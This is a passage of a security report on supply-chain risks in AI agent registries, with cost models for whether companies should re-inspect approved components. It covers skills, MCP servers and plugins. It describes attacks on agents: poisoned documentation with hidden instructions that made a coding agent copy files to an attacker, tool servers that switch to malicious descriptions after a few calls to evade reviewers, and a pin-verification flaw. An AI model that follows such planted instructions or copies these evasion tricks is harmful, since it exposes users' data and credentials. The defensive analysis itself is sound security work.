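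Verifying a publisher's identity doesn't help when an attacker takes over the real publisher's account. In September 2026, attackers exploited the release system of MemTensor, which makes memory software for agents, and obtained the company's tokens for publishing packages. They then released three harmful versions of its OpenClaw plugin, according to ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026). The malware ran whenever the agent's gateway started or the agent recalled something from memory.

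Attackers can also build an audience before adding malicious code. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes research by the security company Zenity Labs on attackers who copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, but the number of victims is probably much lower because download counts can include repeat installations and automated traffic.

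### Content fetched at each use

A component that reads material from somewhere else each time it runs can behave differently without any change to its files. The money-radar skill on ClawHub worked this way, fetching its recommendations from its publisher's website.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes an experiment in which researchers at AIR, a security company, published their own skill, which spread and gave them control of more than 26,000 agents. Antipov (2026), in *26 000 ИИ-агентов скачали «полезный инструмент»*, reports that the agents carried out instructions that were rewritten after they downloaded the skill. AIR made the count itself and sells protection against such skills.

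A skill can also depend on outside material that doesn't exist yet. Aikido, a software security company, found skills in 237 GitHub repositories that directed agents to download and run a package called react-codeshift. Nobody had ever published a package under that name, which a language model had apparently made up. All 237 repositories traced back to one source, mostly as direct copies. A researcher registered the name before an attacker could and tracked the downloads. There were about 74 on the first day, which is normal for a new package because mirrors and security scanners fetch everything. Downloads of unused packages usually stop after that, but this one had one to four a day for the next five days, which Aikido attributes to agents following the skills. The downloads were few, but an attacker who had claimed the name could have made all of these skills harmful without changing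 them.

Documentation services carry a similar risk. In a case Noma Security cites, called ContextCrush, a developer asked the coding agent Cursor for help, and the agent retrieved documentation from a poisoned library on the service Context7. Hidden instructions in the documentation led the agent to copy local files to a location the attacker controlled. A review of the connection to Context7 would not have covered the documentation.

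A scan at admission can at least detect that a component depends on outside material. Snyk, a security company, scans skills on Skills.sh and has a warning category for web addresses that control the agent at runtime. In March 2026 its scanner applied this warning to a reference skill about Claude plugins, according to the audit page for skills.sh's *claude-plugins-reference-2026* (2026).

### Listings that point to someone else's repository

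Some registries, including Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, list skills without storing them. Their command-line tools download each skill from GitHub. When a GitHub user changes account name, GitHub forwards requests from the old address to the new one. But someone else may be able to register the old name and create a repository at the old address, and the listing would then lead to their files. GitHub blocks this for repositories above a certain number of downloads, but not for less popular ones.

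Holzbauer and colleagues looked for listings that could be hijacked this way. They registered the abandoned account names and checked whether GitHub would let them reuse the repository names. They did not create the repositories, so the existing forwarding kept working. They found seven repositories that an attacker could have taken over, with 121 skills pointing to them. Skills.sh listed 77 and SkillsDirectory the other 44. The researchers have kept the account names so that nobody else can use them.

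Most of these skills had few users. Those on Skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, though one had 2,032. The count of seven is a minimum because the researchers had to register each account by hand, so they tested only repositories with at least five stars. AIR reports far larger numbers for takeovers of the repositories behind skills, with 925 skills and 134,000 agents affected. The two counts may differ because of their methods or dates, and AIR has a commercial reason to prefer the broader one.

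Holzbauer and colleagues recommended that both registries distribute the skills themselves, as ClawHub does. When they collected the skills, the registries' indexes still listed 21,800 that no longer existed in the repositories, and 188 repositories had become private or required a login.

Remote servers have an equivalent weakness in their domain names. OX Security analysed 15,465 listed MCP servers, which shared 5,095 distinct hostnames, and found that roughly 117 of the hostnames (2.3%) no longer led anywhere. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), written by an OX researcher, reports that six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. Anyone who bought one would receive requests from every agent still configured to call the old server. The article reports that the servers came from five registries, but Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major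 Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* names three for the same study, so it's unclear how much of the market the sample covers.

### Remote servers that change in place

The publisher of a remote server can change it without releasing a new version. The agent gets the tool descriptions from the running server, which can send different ones at any time.

In August 2026, Pillar Security reported a live server called productivity-suite-mcp that was built to return harmless tool descriptions at first and malicious ones after three calls. Pillar confirmed the switch by sending the remote service ordinary text requests. A registry scan that only reads the list of tools would have retrieved the harmless version. A person who tested each tool might have triggered the change, but a publisher can set the threshold above the number of calls any reviewer is likely to make.

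A user's own approval can become outdated in the same way. OX tested Claude Code with Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a malicious server that first asked to read a harmless file. The user chose to always allow such requests, and the server then obtained a file of passwords and keys without another prompt. Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour of the "always allow" setting, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

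### How pinning works

Pinning fixes an installation to one exact version. For a component in a Git repository, the process has four steps:

1. Git calculates an identifier for each commit, or saved state of the repository, from the files and their history. Changing a single character produces a different identifier.
2. The reviewer examines the files at one commit, and the registry records that commit's identifier in its catalogue.
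3. When a user installs the component, the agent reads the identifier, requests that commit from the repository and confirms that it received the right one.
4. When the publisher adds code, the repository gains a new commit, but the catalogue still lists the old one. Users get the new code only after someone changes the entry.

This kind of pin also protects against repository takeovers. A new owner can't produce different files with the same identifier, so the installation should fail if the original commit is gone.

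A version number is a weaker pin than a commit. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* explains that if a plugin has a version number, existing users receive updates only when that number changes. But the publisher chooses the number, and nothing ties it to particular files. Commit pins have a gap too. In Anthropic's system, a catalogue entry can pin a plugin to a commit, but users can tie the catalogue itself only to a branch or tag, both of which its owner can move. A commit pin therefore protects users from changes by the plugin's publisher, but they still depend on whoever edits the catalogue.

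Pinning a component to one version doesn't necessarily pin the packages it depends on. James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight found that an MCP server pinned to one release had run with 15 sets of dependencies in five weeks, according to Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026). Of its 69 packages, 23 had changed, including the one that handles encryption. The project had published a lock file, which fixes every dependency by its fingerprint, but the package runner didn't use it and chose current versions each time it rebuilt the installation.

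The runner rebuilt it about once every two days. Suppose attackers take over one of those packages and the harmful release stays up for three hours. The chance that a rebuild falls within those hours is about 3 in 48, or 6%. A company with a hundred such machines should expect about six to install the release.

Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry at every launch, installation or image build. The sample is small and Corelight chose it, but the problem is in published instructions that other users presumably follow too. One company that hosts an exchange for agents has since added the problem to its security review.

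Corelight then froze five servers by pinning each to a commit, installing it once from a lock file, starting it without the package runner and turning off update checks. Over two weeks the agents started these servers 457 times, and the installed packages always matched the original list. But frozen code misses security fixes. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the runner would have fetched that day. Lagermann has the servers he maintains checked for known flaws every night.

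Pinning a remote server fixes only its address. The nearest substitute for a commit pin is to save the approved tool descriptions and have the agent compare them with those the server sends in each session. This would have detected the switch that Pillar Security reported, but it can't detect a change in what the server does with the data it receives.

| How the component changes | What the reviewer saw | Does a commit pin prevent it? |
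|---|---|---|
| New release | Files of one version | Yes, if the agent confirms the commit |
| New dependencies | The component's own files, perhaps its dependencies on that day | Only with a lock file that the installer obeys |
| Content fetched at each use | A link | No |
| Repository takeover | Files under the previous owner | Yes, if the agent confirms the commit |
| Remote server altered in place | Tool descriptions and answers on that day | No |

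### Plugin4Shell

On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed that four widely used coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) requested the pinned commit but did not confirm that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore deliver different code while the pin in the catalogue looked intact. That code would run with the user's permissions, without the user having to click on anything.

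The flaw, which AIR named Plugin4Shell, undermined the link between review and installation. Even if a registry had reviewed the plugin properly and recorded the right commit, and the company had chosen only pinned plugins from a marketplace it trusted, the agent could still have installed different code from what the registry reviewed.

The fix has to be made in the agent. After fetching the files, it must compare the identifier of the commit it actually has with the one in the catalogue, and refuse to install if they differ. According to AIR, registries can't restore the guarantee because the agent resolves the pin on the user's machine. A registry could reduce the risk for some agents by accepting plugins only from certain code hosts, but that would exclude hosts the agents officially support and wouldn't help Gemini CLI. Companies therefore have to update the agents, and a machine with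 an old version remains exposed no matter how careful the registry is.

AIR says its customers were not affected, a claim that also advertises its product. Regardless, a pin doesn't guarantee that the approved files are delivered unless someone checks the delivered files against it. Users can make such checks with Docker's signed images and ClawHub's recorded fingerprints. A company that keeps approved files in a private catalogue no longer needs the publisher's repository at installation.

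### When harmful servers turn harmful

These later changes matter more if harmful components often start out harmless. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OX Security's *Plug and Pray* (November 2026) examined 542,207 components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and skills between July and October. For MCP servers, the magazine reports that 67% ran on infrastructure their publishers controlled and that 82% were malicious in the first version OX observed.

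The 82% must be a share of the servers OX had judged malicious. Otherwise four out of five MCP servers would be attacks, far more than any other count supports. It is less clear which servers the 67% covers. The magazine reports it next to OX's finding that it could identify a source owner for 70% of MCP servers and 93% of npm packages, which suggests that it covers all the servers examined. But other MCP figures in the article cover only flagged servers, and the article gives no denominator for either the 82% or the 67%. Neither figure describes the 15,465 listed servers in OX's earlier study, which was about hostnames.

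If the 67% covers all servers, registries and companies can't inspect the running code of two-thirds of them, before or after approval. If it covers only flagged servers, it shows where attackers prefer to run their software and is weak evidence about ordinary publishers.

Even if 82% of malicious servers are harmful on arrival, catching later changes can help a registry about as much as perfecting its admission check. Suppose 100 malicious servers apply and the check misses 25% of those that are already harmful. It stops about 61 and admits the other 39, about 21 that it missed and 18 that become harmful later. In general, the share admitted is 1 − *s*(1 − *m*), where *s* is the share that is harmful on arrival and *m* is the miss rate. A perfect admission check would reduce the 39 to 18, while catching every later change would reduce it to 21. Later checks also give the registry another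 chance to find the 21 it missed.

The true share of servers that start out harmful may be lower than 82%. OX counted from the first version it observed, so a server that turned harmful before July would appear to have started out harmful. A remote server has no public version history, so an outsider may never learn that it was once clean.

Counting servers also gives each one the same weight, however many users it has. A component that is malicious from its first version has to attract users, whereas one that becomes malicious later already has them. Postmark-mcp had 1,500 weekly downloads when it became malicious. A company that installs only established components will probably meet fewer that were malicious from the start, so later changes are likely to make up more than 18% of its risk.

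### Rescanning

Checking listings again costs little. The repository check by Holzbauer and colleagues cost about one US cent per skill, or about 0.2 cents when the language model could reuse earlier processing. At those prices, checking all 238,180 skills in their collection once would cost between $500 and $2,300. They suggest that registries concentrate on new and widely installed skills.

A rescan has to download the current files of any skill that the registry only links to, and follow the links in any component that reads outside material. It also has to cover prose as well as code. Among the components flagged in *Plug and Pray*, 26% of skills contained prompt injection or tool poisoning and none ran code at installation, compared with 22% and 16% of MCP servers.

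Daily scans will often miss a hijacked release because, as Corelight points out, it may be available for only minutes or hours before the package index removes it. Machines that installed it before then still have it. The publisher of a remote server may also recognise a scanner's requests and return the approved descriptions instead of the changed ones. Comparing descriptions inside each user's agent avoids this problem because the agent receives the same text the model will read.

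### Removal and installed copies

Taking a component off a registry stops new installations. Whether it does anything about existing ones depends on the agent and on the user.

On 17 November 2026, attackers published two harmful releases of Agent Framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building agents, on the Python package index PyPI. The toolkit isn't a component, but PyPI also supplies many local MCP servers. Agent Framework had 192,534 downloads a month, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026). PyPI quarantined the first release, version 1.26.1, but this did not end the attackers' access to the publishing account, and they uploaded version 1.26.2, which PyPI also quarantined.

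The quarantine did not protect machines that already had either release installed. The harmful code ran each time Python started, even if nobody used the toolkit, and collected passwords and keys while the toolkit worked normally. The security company StepSecurity advised users to isolate those machines, rebuild them from a clean base and pin the package to version 1.26.0. It warned that changing stored passwords would not cancel any access tokens that cloud services had already issued to the malware, though it had not confirmed that any were issued.

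Users of postmark-mcp also had to do the cleanup themselves, and a recall can't recover emails that were already copied. BeyondMachines' *First malicious MCP Server discovered* advised them to uninstall the package, replace any credentials that had appeared in emails and search their mail logs for messages sent to the attacker's domain.

An agent vendor can build recall into the agent. Since version 2.1.193, Claude Code has let the maintainer of a plugin catalogue mark a plugin as removed so that the change reaches existing users, according to Anthropic's guide to creating marketplaces. Removing a marketplace from Claude Code also uninstalls every plugin the user installed from it. But the removal mark is part of the catalogue, so it should take effect only after Claude Code refreshes its copy, and automatic refreshing is off by default for third-party marketplaces. Leaving it off protects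 a company from bad updates but can delay the notice that an installed plugin is bad. A company that freezes its components needs another source of warnings, such as security bulletins or a nightly check against lists of known flaws.

When a registry removes a remote server's listing, the agent keeps the server's address. Unless the agent's vendor also blocks the connection, the agent can keep calling the server until someone in the company deletes the address.

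## What an enterprise's own inspection adds

A company's own inspection repeats some of the registry's work and adds checks that depend on the company's systems. In an invented example, a company wants its support agent to answer questions about customers, and a developer proposes a local MCP server that reads the customer database. A small software firm publishes the server on npm.

### Inspecting a local server

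The inspector first checks the publisher and whether the package on npm matches the public source code. Some npm releases carry provenance, a signed record of the repository and build process that produced them. Among packages that release regularly, *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found provenance on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly drawn ones. If a release has no provenance, the company can build the server from source itself. The inspector also checks that someone still maintains the server, because many popular MCP servers have been abandoned, according to the NSA.

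A release without provenance is more suspicious if earlier releases had it. The package manager pnpm can refuse such releases automatically. Santos-Grueiro tested this rule on 12 past attacks that used stolen credentials, and it flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases. The attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past the rule by adding evidence of their own. The rule also blocks legitimate releases. In a test of about 2,000 packages, 92 installations failed, 29 of them because the rule blocked semver 6.3.1, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. The inspector should therefore ask the publisher about missing provenance before drawing a conclusion.

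The next step is to compare the code with the description. The NSA advises companies that audit code to apply their strictest review to MCP servers. SkillProbe, an auditing system for skills by Guo and colleagues, uses a method that a person can also follow. It lists each ability as a resource and a level of access, once from the documentation and once from the code, and compares the two lists. The database server's documentation might list only "customer table, read". If the list from the code also includes "internet, send", the server has an undeclared ability, and the inspector should reject the server or get an explanation. If the documentation claims write access that the code never uses, the company should still refuse that access, because a later version could use it.

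How the server builds its queries matters most in this example. A tool that accepts any database command lets a hijacked agent read every table the server can reach, while one that accepts only a customer number, and checks that the input is one, returns a single record per call.

The inspector reads the tool descriptions separately, looking for instructions about other tools and for persuasive language. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. It recommends writing descriptions in a standard format, without persuasive language.

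The server's own code may be a small part of what the company installs. Corelight's example had 69 packages, and few companies would read them all. The inspector can list them in a software bill of materials, check the list against known flaws and keep the lock file so that later installations match. Datadog points out in *Dependency cooldowns* that scanners such as its own GuardDog catch a malicious package only if they have a rule for the signs the attacker leaves.

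The company then decides what access to grant, whatever the server requests. The installation guide may ask for an administrator's database login. The company can instead create a read-only account limited to the columns that support staff need, such as names and delivery dates. The database enforces this limit, so it holds even if the inspector misread the code. The NSA cites the GitHub MCP server as an example of overly broad access. Users granted it blanket access to their repositories, which let malicious tools read private content and publish it in public repositories.

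Code review can miss behaviour that depends on a hidden trigger, so the inspector also runs the server in an isolated environment with invented customer records and fake passwords, and records its network traffic. This server should contact only the database. If an invented customer's name appears in a request to an outside address, the server is almost certainly stealing data.

A short test run is weak evidence that a tool server is safe. According to the NSA, the malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration switched to harmful instructions after its second use. The inspector should therefore call each tool many times and compare the tool descriptions before and after.

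Approval should involve the person responsible for the customer data, because the security team may not know whether support agents need that data. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using only components that the system's owner fully understands and whose risks the owner accepts. The approval should name the exact version, the database account and the agents that may use the server, and it should lapse when any of these changes. Badhe and Tiwari list changes that can make a trusted skill harmful, including new permissions, new instructions under an unchanged description, more powerful tools and compromised dependencies, and each is a good reason to inspect a server again.

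Finally, the company copies the approved files into a private catalogue and sets its agents to install only from there. The NSA suggests using the MCP Registry service for internal catalogues and keeping an inventory of versions, patches and known problems. Agents must not also search public registries, because some agent software looks up a tool's name in either public registries or local modules, and the NSA reports that attackers could exploit matching names to load their own code.

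A private catalogue covers only the agents the company knows about. TechInformed cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their systems. A security vendor, Token Security, commissioned the survey, so the figure may be too high. The NSA recommends regular network scans for unapproved MCP servers.

### What changes for a remote server

If the publisher offers the same server only as a remote service, the company can still check the publisher's identity, limit the server's access and decide who approves it. It can carry out the other steps only partly or not at all.

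| Step | Could a registry do it once for everybody? | Possible for a remote server? | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher and source | Yes | Publisher only | Contract with the publisher |
| Code against description | Yes, for one exact version | No, only the descriptions are visible | Narrow credentials |
| Dependencies | Yes, for one exact version | No | Package list from the publisher |
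| Permissions | No | Yes | None needed |
| Isolated run | Partly, without the company's own setup | Only the answers are visible | Logs of all calls |
| Approval | No | Yes | None needed |
| Private catalogue | No | Only the address and saved tool descriptions | Comparison of descriptions in each session |

The NSA advises companies to always prefer a local server for private data, which in this example would mean choosing a different product. A company that uses this product anyway can require notice of changes, a list of dependencies and limits on where customer data may go in its contract, but it can't tell from the contract whether the publisher complies.

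Narrow credentials limit the damage if a remote server misbehaves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete. According to the NSA, the MCP specification does not require access tokens to expire, so the inspector has to test whether they do. It would be better for the company to put its own small interface in front of the database. The interface would return one customer's delivery status at a time, and the remote server would never hold a database login.

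Logging helps the company work out what happened. The NSA recommends recording each tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, and where feasible a fingerprint of the result. If the publisher later turns out to be dishonest, the company can tell which customers' data the server received, but not what the server did with it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents should have no write access to the logs, so a hijacked agent can't erase the record of its actions.

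### What only the company can know

Reviewing the code of one exact version should give the same result whoever does it, so a registry could do it once for all its users. But a registry can't judge how dangerous a correct program is in a particular company. A database server is fairly harmless when it reads a public product list and much riskier when it reads customer records. The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, with a weather tool in a public zone and health or financial records under separate, explicit control.

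A tool's risk also depends on the access of the agent that uses it. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. A registry that assessed only the tool could have correctly rated it low-risk.

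### Risks that appear only in combination

The number of possible skill combinations doubles with each added skill, so checking them all for danger is impractical. SkillProbe, from Guo and colleagues, instead gives each skill two kinds of label. One describes risky output, such as sensitive data or unchecked text from outside. The other describes risky handling of input, such as passing it to a command line. SkillProbe then uses nine rules to identify which kinds of output are dangerous with which kinds of input handling.

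In the example company, the database server's output would get the sensitive-data label. The server and an email tool that sends material to outside addresses together match the rule for data theft. A tool that reads web pages and another that runs commands together match the rule for command injection.

Guo and colleagues audited the 2,500 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub in March 2026 and found 499 that matched at least one rule. They mapped 75,373 links between these skills, which connected every skill to every other directly or indirectly, and concluded that the risk from combining skills is system-wide.

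The network is weaker evidence than it looks. Two skills are linked if they match the same rule, even if the output of one cannot reach the other. The 28,441 links for "fact poisoning", in which manipulative text ends up in an agent's stored data, are exactly the number of pairs among 239 skills, and any group of skills with a common label would produce a network this dense. SkillProbe also inferred the labels from fixed rules and a language model's judgement, without running an attack. Its results depended heavily on the model used. It approved 55% of the 20 most popular skills with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 95% with GPT-5.2-Codex.

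Guo and colleagues cite research in which attacks that chained individually harmless tools succeeded more than 90% of the time. It is still unknown how often companies install dangerous combinations, because no study has looked at the sets of components they run.

The labels suggest a sensible division of work between the registry and the company. The registry could publish labels for each component, and the company could match a new component against those it already has. With 30 components installed, a new one creates 30 pairs to check. The company would then adjust the result for its own setup, for example by ignoring the data theft rule if the email tool can send only to colleagues.

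### Controls that need no verdict on the component

Some controls limit damage without anyone deciding whether a component is harmful. For example, an allowlist restricts agents to approved tools and versions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want companies to verify the list regularly, because an outdated one may permit more than intended.

For sandboxes, the NSA names isolation features built into operating systems, such as AppContainers on Windows and SELinux on Linux, and recommends blocking access to any files or internal networks that a server doesn't need. It also recommends an outgoing proxy, which allows connections only to listed addresses. For the database server, that list comes from the test run. A proxy would not have helped against money-radar, the skill that gave biased financial advice, because the service needed its publisher's website to work.

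Least privilege means giving the agent and its components only the access that a task requires, and checking that access at each request. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a support agent checks permissions only at startup, so an attacker who compromises its scheduling component can use account functions that should have required a fresh check. The agencies also want a person to approve actions that are costly or hard to reverse, under rules that people set in advance and the agent cannot change.

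### Waiting before adopting a new version

A company can also refuse every release until it has been public for some days, in the hope that others will find any malicious code first. William Woodruff argued for these "dependency cooldowns" in November 2025. Nesbitt reports in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (2026) that eight of the ten supply chain attacks Woodruff examined lasted less than a week. The attack on Nx, a set of tools for building software, was much shorter. According to Schneider, in *Dependency cooldowns*, attackers published the malicious packages at 22:32 UTC on 26 August 2025, and npm removed them within an hour of receiving a warning at 02:44. By then, the attackers had stolen passwords and keys from thousands of developers.

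In a later, more detailed analysis, Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 2018 to 2026, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them. The other five came from two of the 12 attacks, so a one-day wait would have stopped ten attacks completely. A three-day wait would have kept out 40 releases, as many as a seven-day wait, because none of those 40 stayed online longer than two and a half days. The remaining release has no known removal time.

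Both analyses cover only attacks that somebody discovered, so they over-represent short ones. An attack that went unnoticed for a year might appear in neither. The packages came from npm and PyPI, which supply many local MCP servers, but the results may not carry over to skill registries. Waiting works only if someone finds the malware quickly and the registry removes it. Omnicogg stayed on ClawHub for weeks after JFrog reported it, so waiting a week would not have helped.

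Critics doubt how much waiting achieves. insanitybit (2025), in *On dependency cooldowns*, accepts that there may be no need to rush but questions whether delay solves the problem of malicious packages. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that companies using cooldowns depend on someone else to find the attack. This objection is strongest if victims are the ones who notice attacks. It is weaker if security companies find most malware by scanning new releases, since they can do so even when nobody installs it.

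Datadog points out that a waiting period also does nothing about unintentional flaws, which can remain in a package for years. It can prolong them by delaying their fixes. Companies therefore need a quick way to exempt urgent fixes. pnpm and Yarn, two JavaScript package managers, allow exemptions for chosen packages, according to Willison (2026).

The default settings may also be weaker than they seem. Since version 11, pnpm has applied a one-day wait by default, but Santos-Grueiro notes that it still installs a release less than a day old if no older one fits. In recent versions the wait is strict only if the user sets it explicitly. The feature was first meant to prevent breakage rather than to improve security. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) traces it to 2019, when the update tool Renovate added a delay because npm lets publishers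 withdraw releases within 72 hours, which could break the software of anyone who had adopted them immediately.

### Official guidance and the missing measurements

The two main official documents, both from May 2026, recommend most of these steps, including sandboxes, minimal access, detailed logs and an internal record of approved components. They differ on the example company's plan. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably exclude customer records. The NSA is one of those partners, but its own document sets conditions for using MCP with private data.

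Neither document settles whether a registry's review can replace any of these steps. The joint guidance tells companies to verify that components come from "trusted sources" but doesn't say whether a reviewed marketplace is one. It also tells them to keep components up to date, which conflicts with delaying updates unless the company makes exceptions for fixes. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US agency CISA are among its co-authors. The guidance also refers readers to general frameworks on secure software development, network access and AI risk from the US standards body NIST, which is not a co-author.

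Neither the agencies nor the scanner studies give a miss rate for a complete enterprise inspection. There are figures for some individual controls, such as Santos-Grueiro's for waiting and Corelight's for frozen installations. A company could measure its own inspection by slipping harmful test servers into its approval queue, as Cheng and colleagues did with Amazon and Google, and withdrawing them before anyone installs them.

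## When registry review can replace enterprise inspection

Most components that pass a registry's review are harmless, so a company that inspects them again will usually find nothing wrong. Whether it should inspect them anyway depends on how likely an approved component is to be harmful, how much damage it could do, and how many of the registry's mistakes the company would catch.

### The chance that a passed component is harmful

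The chance *p* that a passed component is harmful follows from the base rate *b*, the miss rate *m* and the false alarm rate *f*:

*p* = *bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*))

Suppose, for illustration, that publishers submit 100,000 components, *b* is 0.5%, *m* is 30% and *f* is 20%. The review passes 150 of the 500 harmful components and 79,600 of the 99,500 harmless ones, so *p* is 150 in 79,750, or about 0.19%. If a company installs 40 passed components, and each independently has probability *p* of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴⁰, or about 7%.

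Surveys of listed skills give similar values. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* confirmed 131 malicious skills among roughly 134,000 (0.1%), and *MalSkills* confirmed 400 among about 150,000 (0.27%). These skills were already listed, so the surveys come closer to estimating *p* than *b*. Both figures are minimums because the search methods miss some malicious skills, and neither includes skills that are vulnerable but not malicious.

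The 7% figure assumes that the 40 components are independent. If they all came from one publisher, the chance of any harm would be closer to 0.19%, but all 40 might turn out harmful together. Combining components also adds a risk that *p* leaves out. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) searched 1,520 skills and found signs that 70.5% could send data over the network and 45.6% could read files. At those rates, a typical set of 40 would include about 28 that could send data and 18 that could read files, and the two abilities together are enough to steal data. The true shares are probably lower, because the search also counted skills whose text only mentions an ability.

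### When a second inspection pays

Let *q* be the share of the registry's missed components that the company's inspection would catch, *c* the cost of inspecting one component, and *L* the average loss from installing a harmful one. Inspection saves *pqL* per component on average, so it pays when

*L* > *c* / (*pq*)

If inspection costs $2,000 per component and *q* is 60%, the threshold is about $1.8 million, because the company would have to inspect 886 components on average to catch one harmful one. If *q* is 10%, the threshold rises to about $10.6 million.

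IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, which falls between the two thresholds and would justify the better inspection but not the worse one. The study covered 602 organisations, all of which had suffered breaches, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). But *L* also has to account for harmful components that don't lead to a breach. If one in three harmful components led to a breach and the others caused no loss, *L* would be about $1.7 million, slightly too low to justify even the better inspection.

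The formula also leaves out the cost of rejecting harmless components. If inspection wrongly rejects 5% of them and finding a replacement costs $10,000, each inspection costs another $500 on average, and the threshold rises from $1.8 million to $2.2 million.

### How the answer moves

The table changes one assumption at a time. In every row, *c* is $2,000 and *q* is 60% unless the first column gives another value.

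| Changed assumption | Chance that a passed component is harmful | Chance of at least one among 40 | Loss above which inspection pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19% | 7% | $1.8 million |
| *b* = 0.16% | 0.06% | 2.4% | $5.6 million |
| *b* = 1.9% | 0.72% | 25% | $0.46 million |
| *b* = 4% | 1.5% | 46% | $0.22 million |
| *m* = 7% | 0.04% | 1.7% | $7.6 million |
| *m* = 100% | 0.62% | 22% | $0.53 million |
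| *f* = 5% | 0.16% | 6% | $2.1 million |
| *f* = 50% | 0.30% | 11% | $1.1 million |
| *q* = 30% | 0.19% | 7% | $3.5 million |
| *c* = $500 | 0.19% | 7% | $0.44 million |

The threshold varies most with the base rate, because estimates of the base rate differ so widely. Liu and colleagues found 0.16%, which would rise to 4% if their unconfirmed "dormant" skills were malicious. Snyk found 1.9%, based on confirmed harmful instructions in 76 of 3,984 ClawHub skills. The threshold changes by a factor of about 25 between the lowest and highest of these estimates.

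The false alarm rate has little effect on the risk. A review that flags more harmless components leaves fewer of them in the registry, which slightly raises the harmful share of what remains.

The miss rate depends on which attacks the registry receives. *MalSkillBench* (2026) ran VirusTotal on 3,944 malicious skills, most of them built by researchers to cover many kinds of attack, and VirusTotal missed 78%. Among the 703 that real attackers had published, it missed 12%. With a base rate of 0.5% and the measured false alarm rate of 0.1%, the threshold is about $0.85 million at the 78% miss rate and $5.5 million at the 12% rate. The 12% rate is probably too optimistic, because researchers had publicly reported many of the 703 skills before the test and antivirus companies may have learned to recognise them. The false alarm rate is also optimistic, because the harmless skills in the test had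 already passed ClawHub's screening.

A weak scanner is barely better than no check. Yang and colleagues found that ClawHub's own static analysis engine missed 92.6% of malicious skills, although it never blocked a harmless one. If 0.5% of submitted skills were malicious, a registry that relied on this engine alone would still have malicious code in 0.46% of the skills it approved. ClawHub combines the engine with other scanners.

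Nobody has measured *m* for a registry's complete review, *b* for tool servers and plugins, *q* for a company, or the average loss *L*. Even the 0.16% figure leaves out official, curated skill collections. The thresholds can therefore help a company compare choices, but they aren't forecasts.

### Inspection that repeats the registry's work

The harmful components that passed review are the ones that are hard to detect with the registry's methods. A company's inspection may catch 60% of all harmful components but a much smaller share of those that passed review.

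If the company reruns a scanner that uses only fixed rules, it gets the same answer as the registry, and *q* is zero. Scanners based on language models are less consistent. Yang and colleagues ran several of them three times on the same skills. On one collection from real registries, SkillSpector changed its verdict on 57.4% of the skills and AI-Infra-Guard on 64.3%. A second run may therefore catch something the first missed, but only by chance, and it may also raise new false alarms. An attacker could exploit the same randomness by resubmitting a skill until it passes.

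Using a different scanner helps less than one might expect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a test by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. According to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), other experiments, including some sponsored by NASA and the nuclear industry, have repeated this result. Programs written by language models show the same pattern. In a study of twelve models cited in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a majority vote among five programs from different models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. These experiments didn't test security scanners, but scanners built on similar models probably share blind spots too.

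If *m*′ is the company's miss rate for harmful components in general, and *r* is the correlation between its misses and the registry's, then

*q* = (1 − *m*′) − *r*√(*m*′(1 − *m*′)(1 − *m*) / *m*)

With a registry miss rate of 30% and a company miss rate of 40%, *q*, the share of the registry's misses that the company catches, is 60% if the two sets of misses are unrelated. If they have a correlation of 0.5, *q* falls to 23% and the threshold rises to $4.7 million. At 0.8, the company misses almost everything the registry missed.

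Inspection is therefore most useful for attacks that the registry's check tends to miss. In *MalSkillBench*, 609 of the 703 real attacks delivered malware, usually through a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those 609, but only 16.7% of the skills that stole data, 9.1% of those that stole credentials and 6.7% of those that raised their own privileges. Only about four of its roughly 85 misses delivered malware. If a registry relied on VirusTotal, a company that checked again for malware downloads would find almost nothing, while one that looked for undeclared access to passwords and data might find much more.

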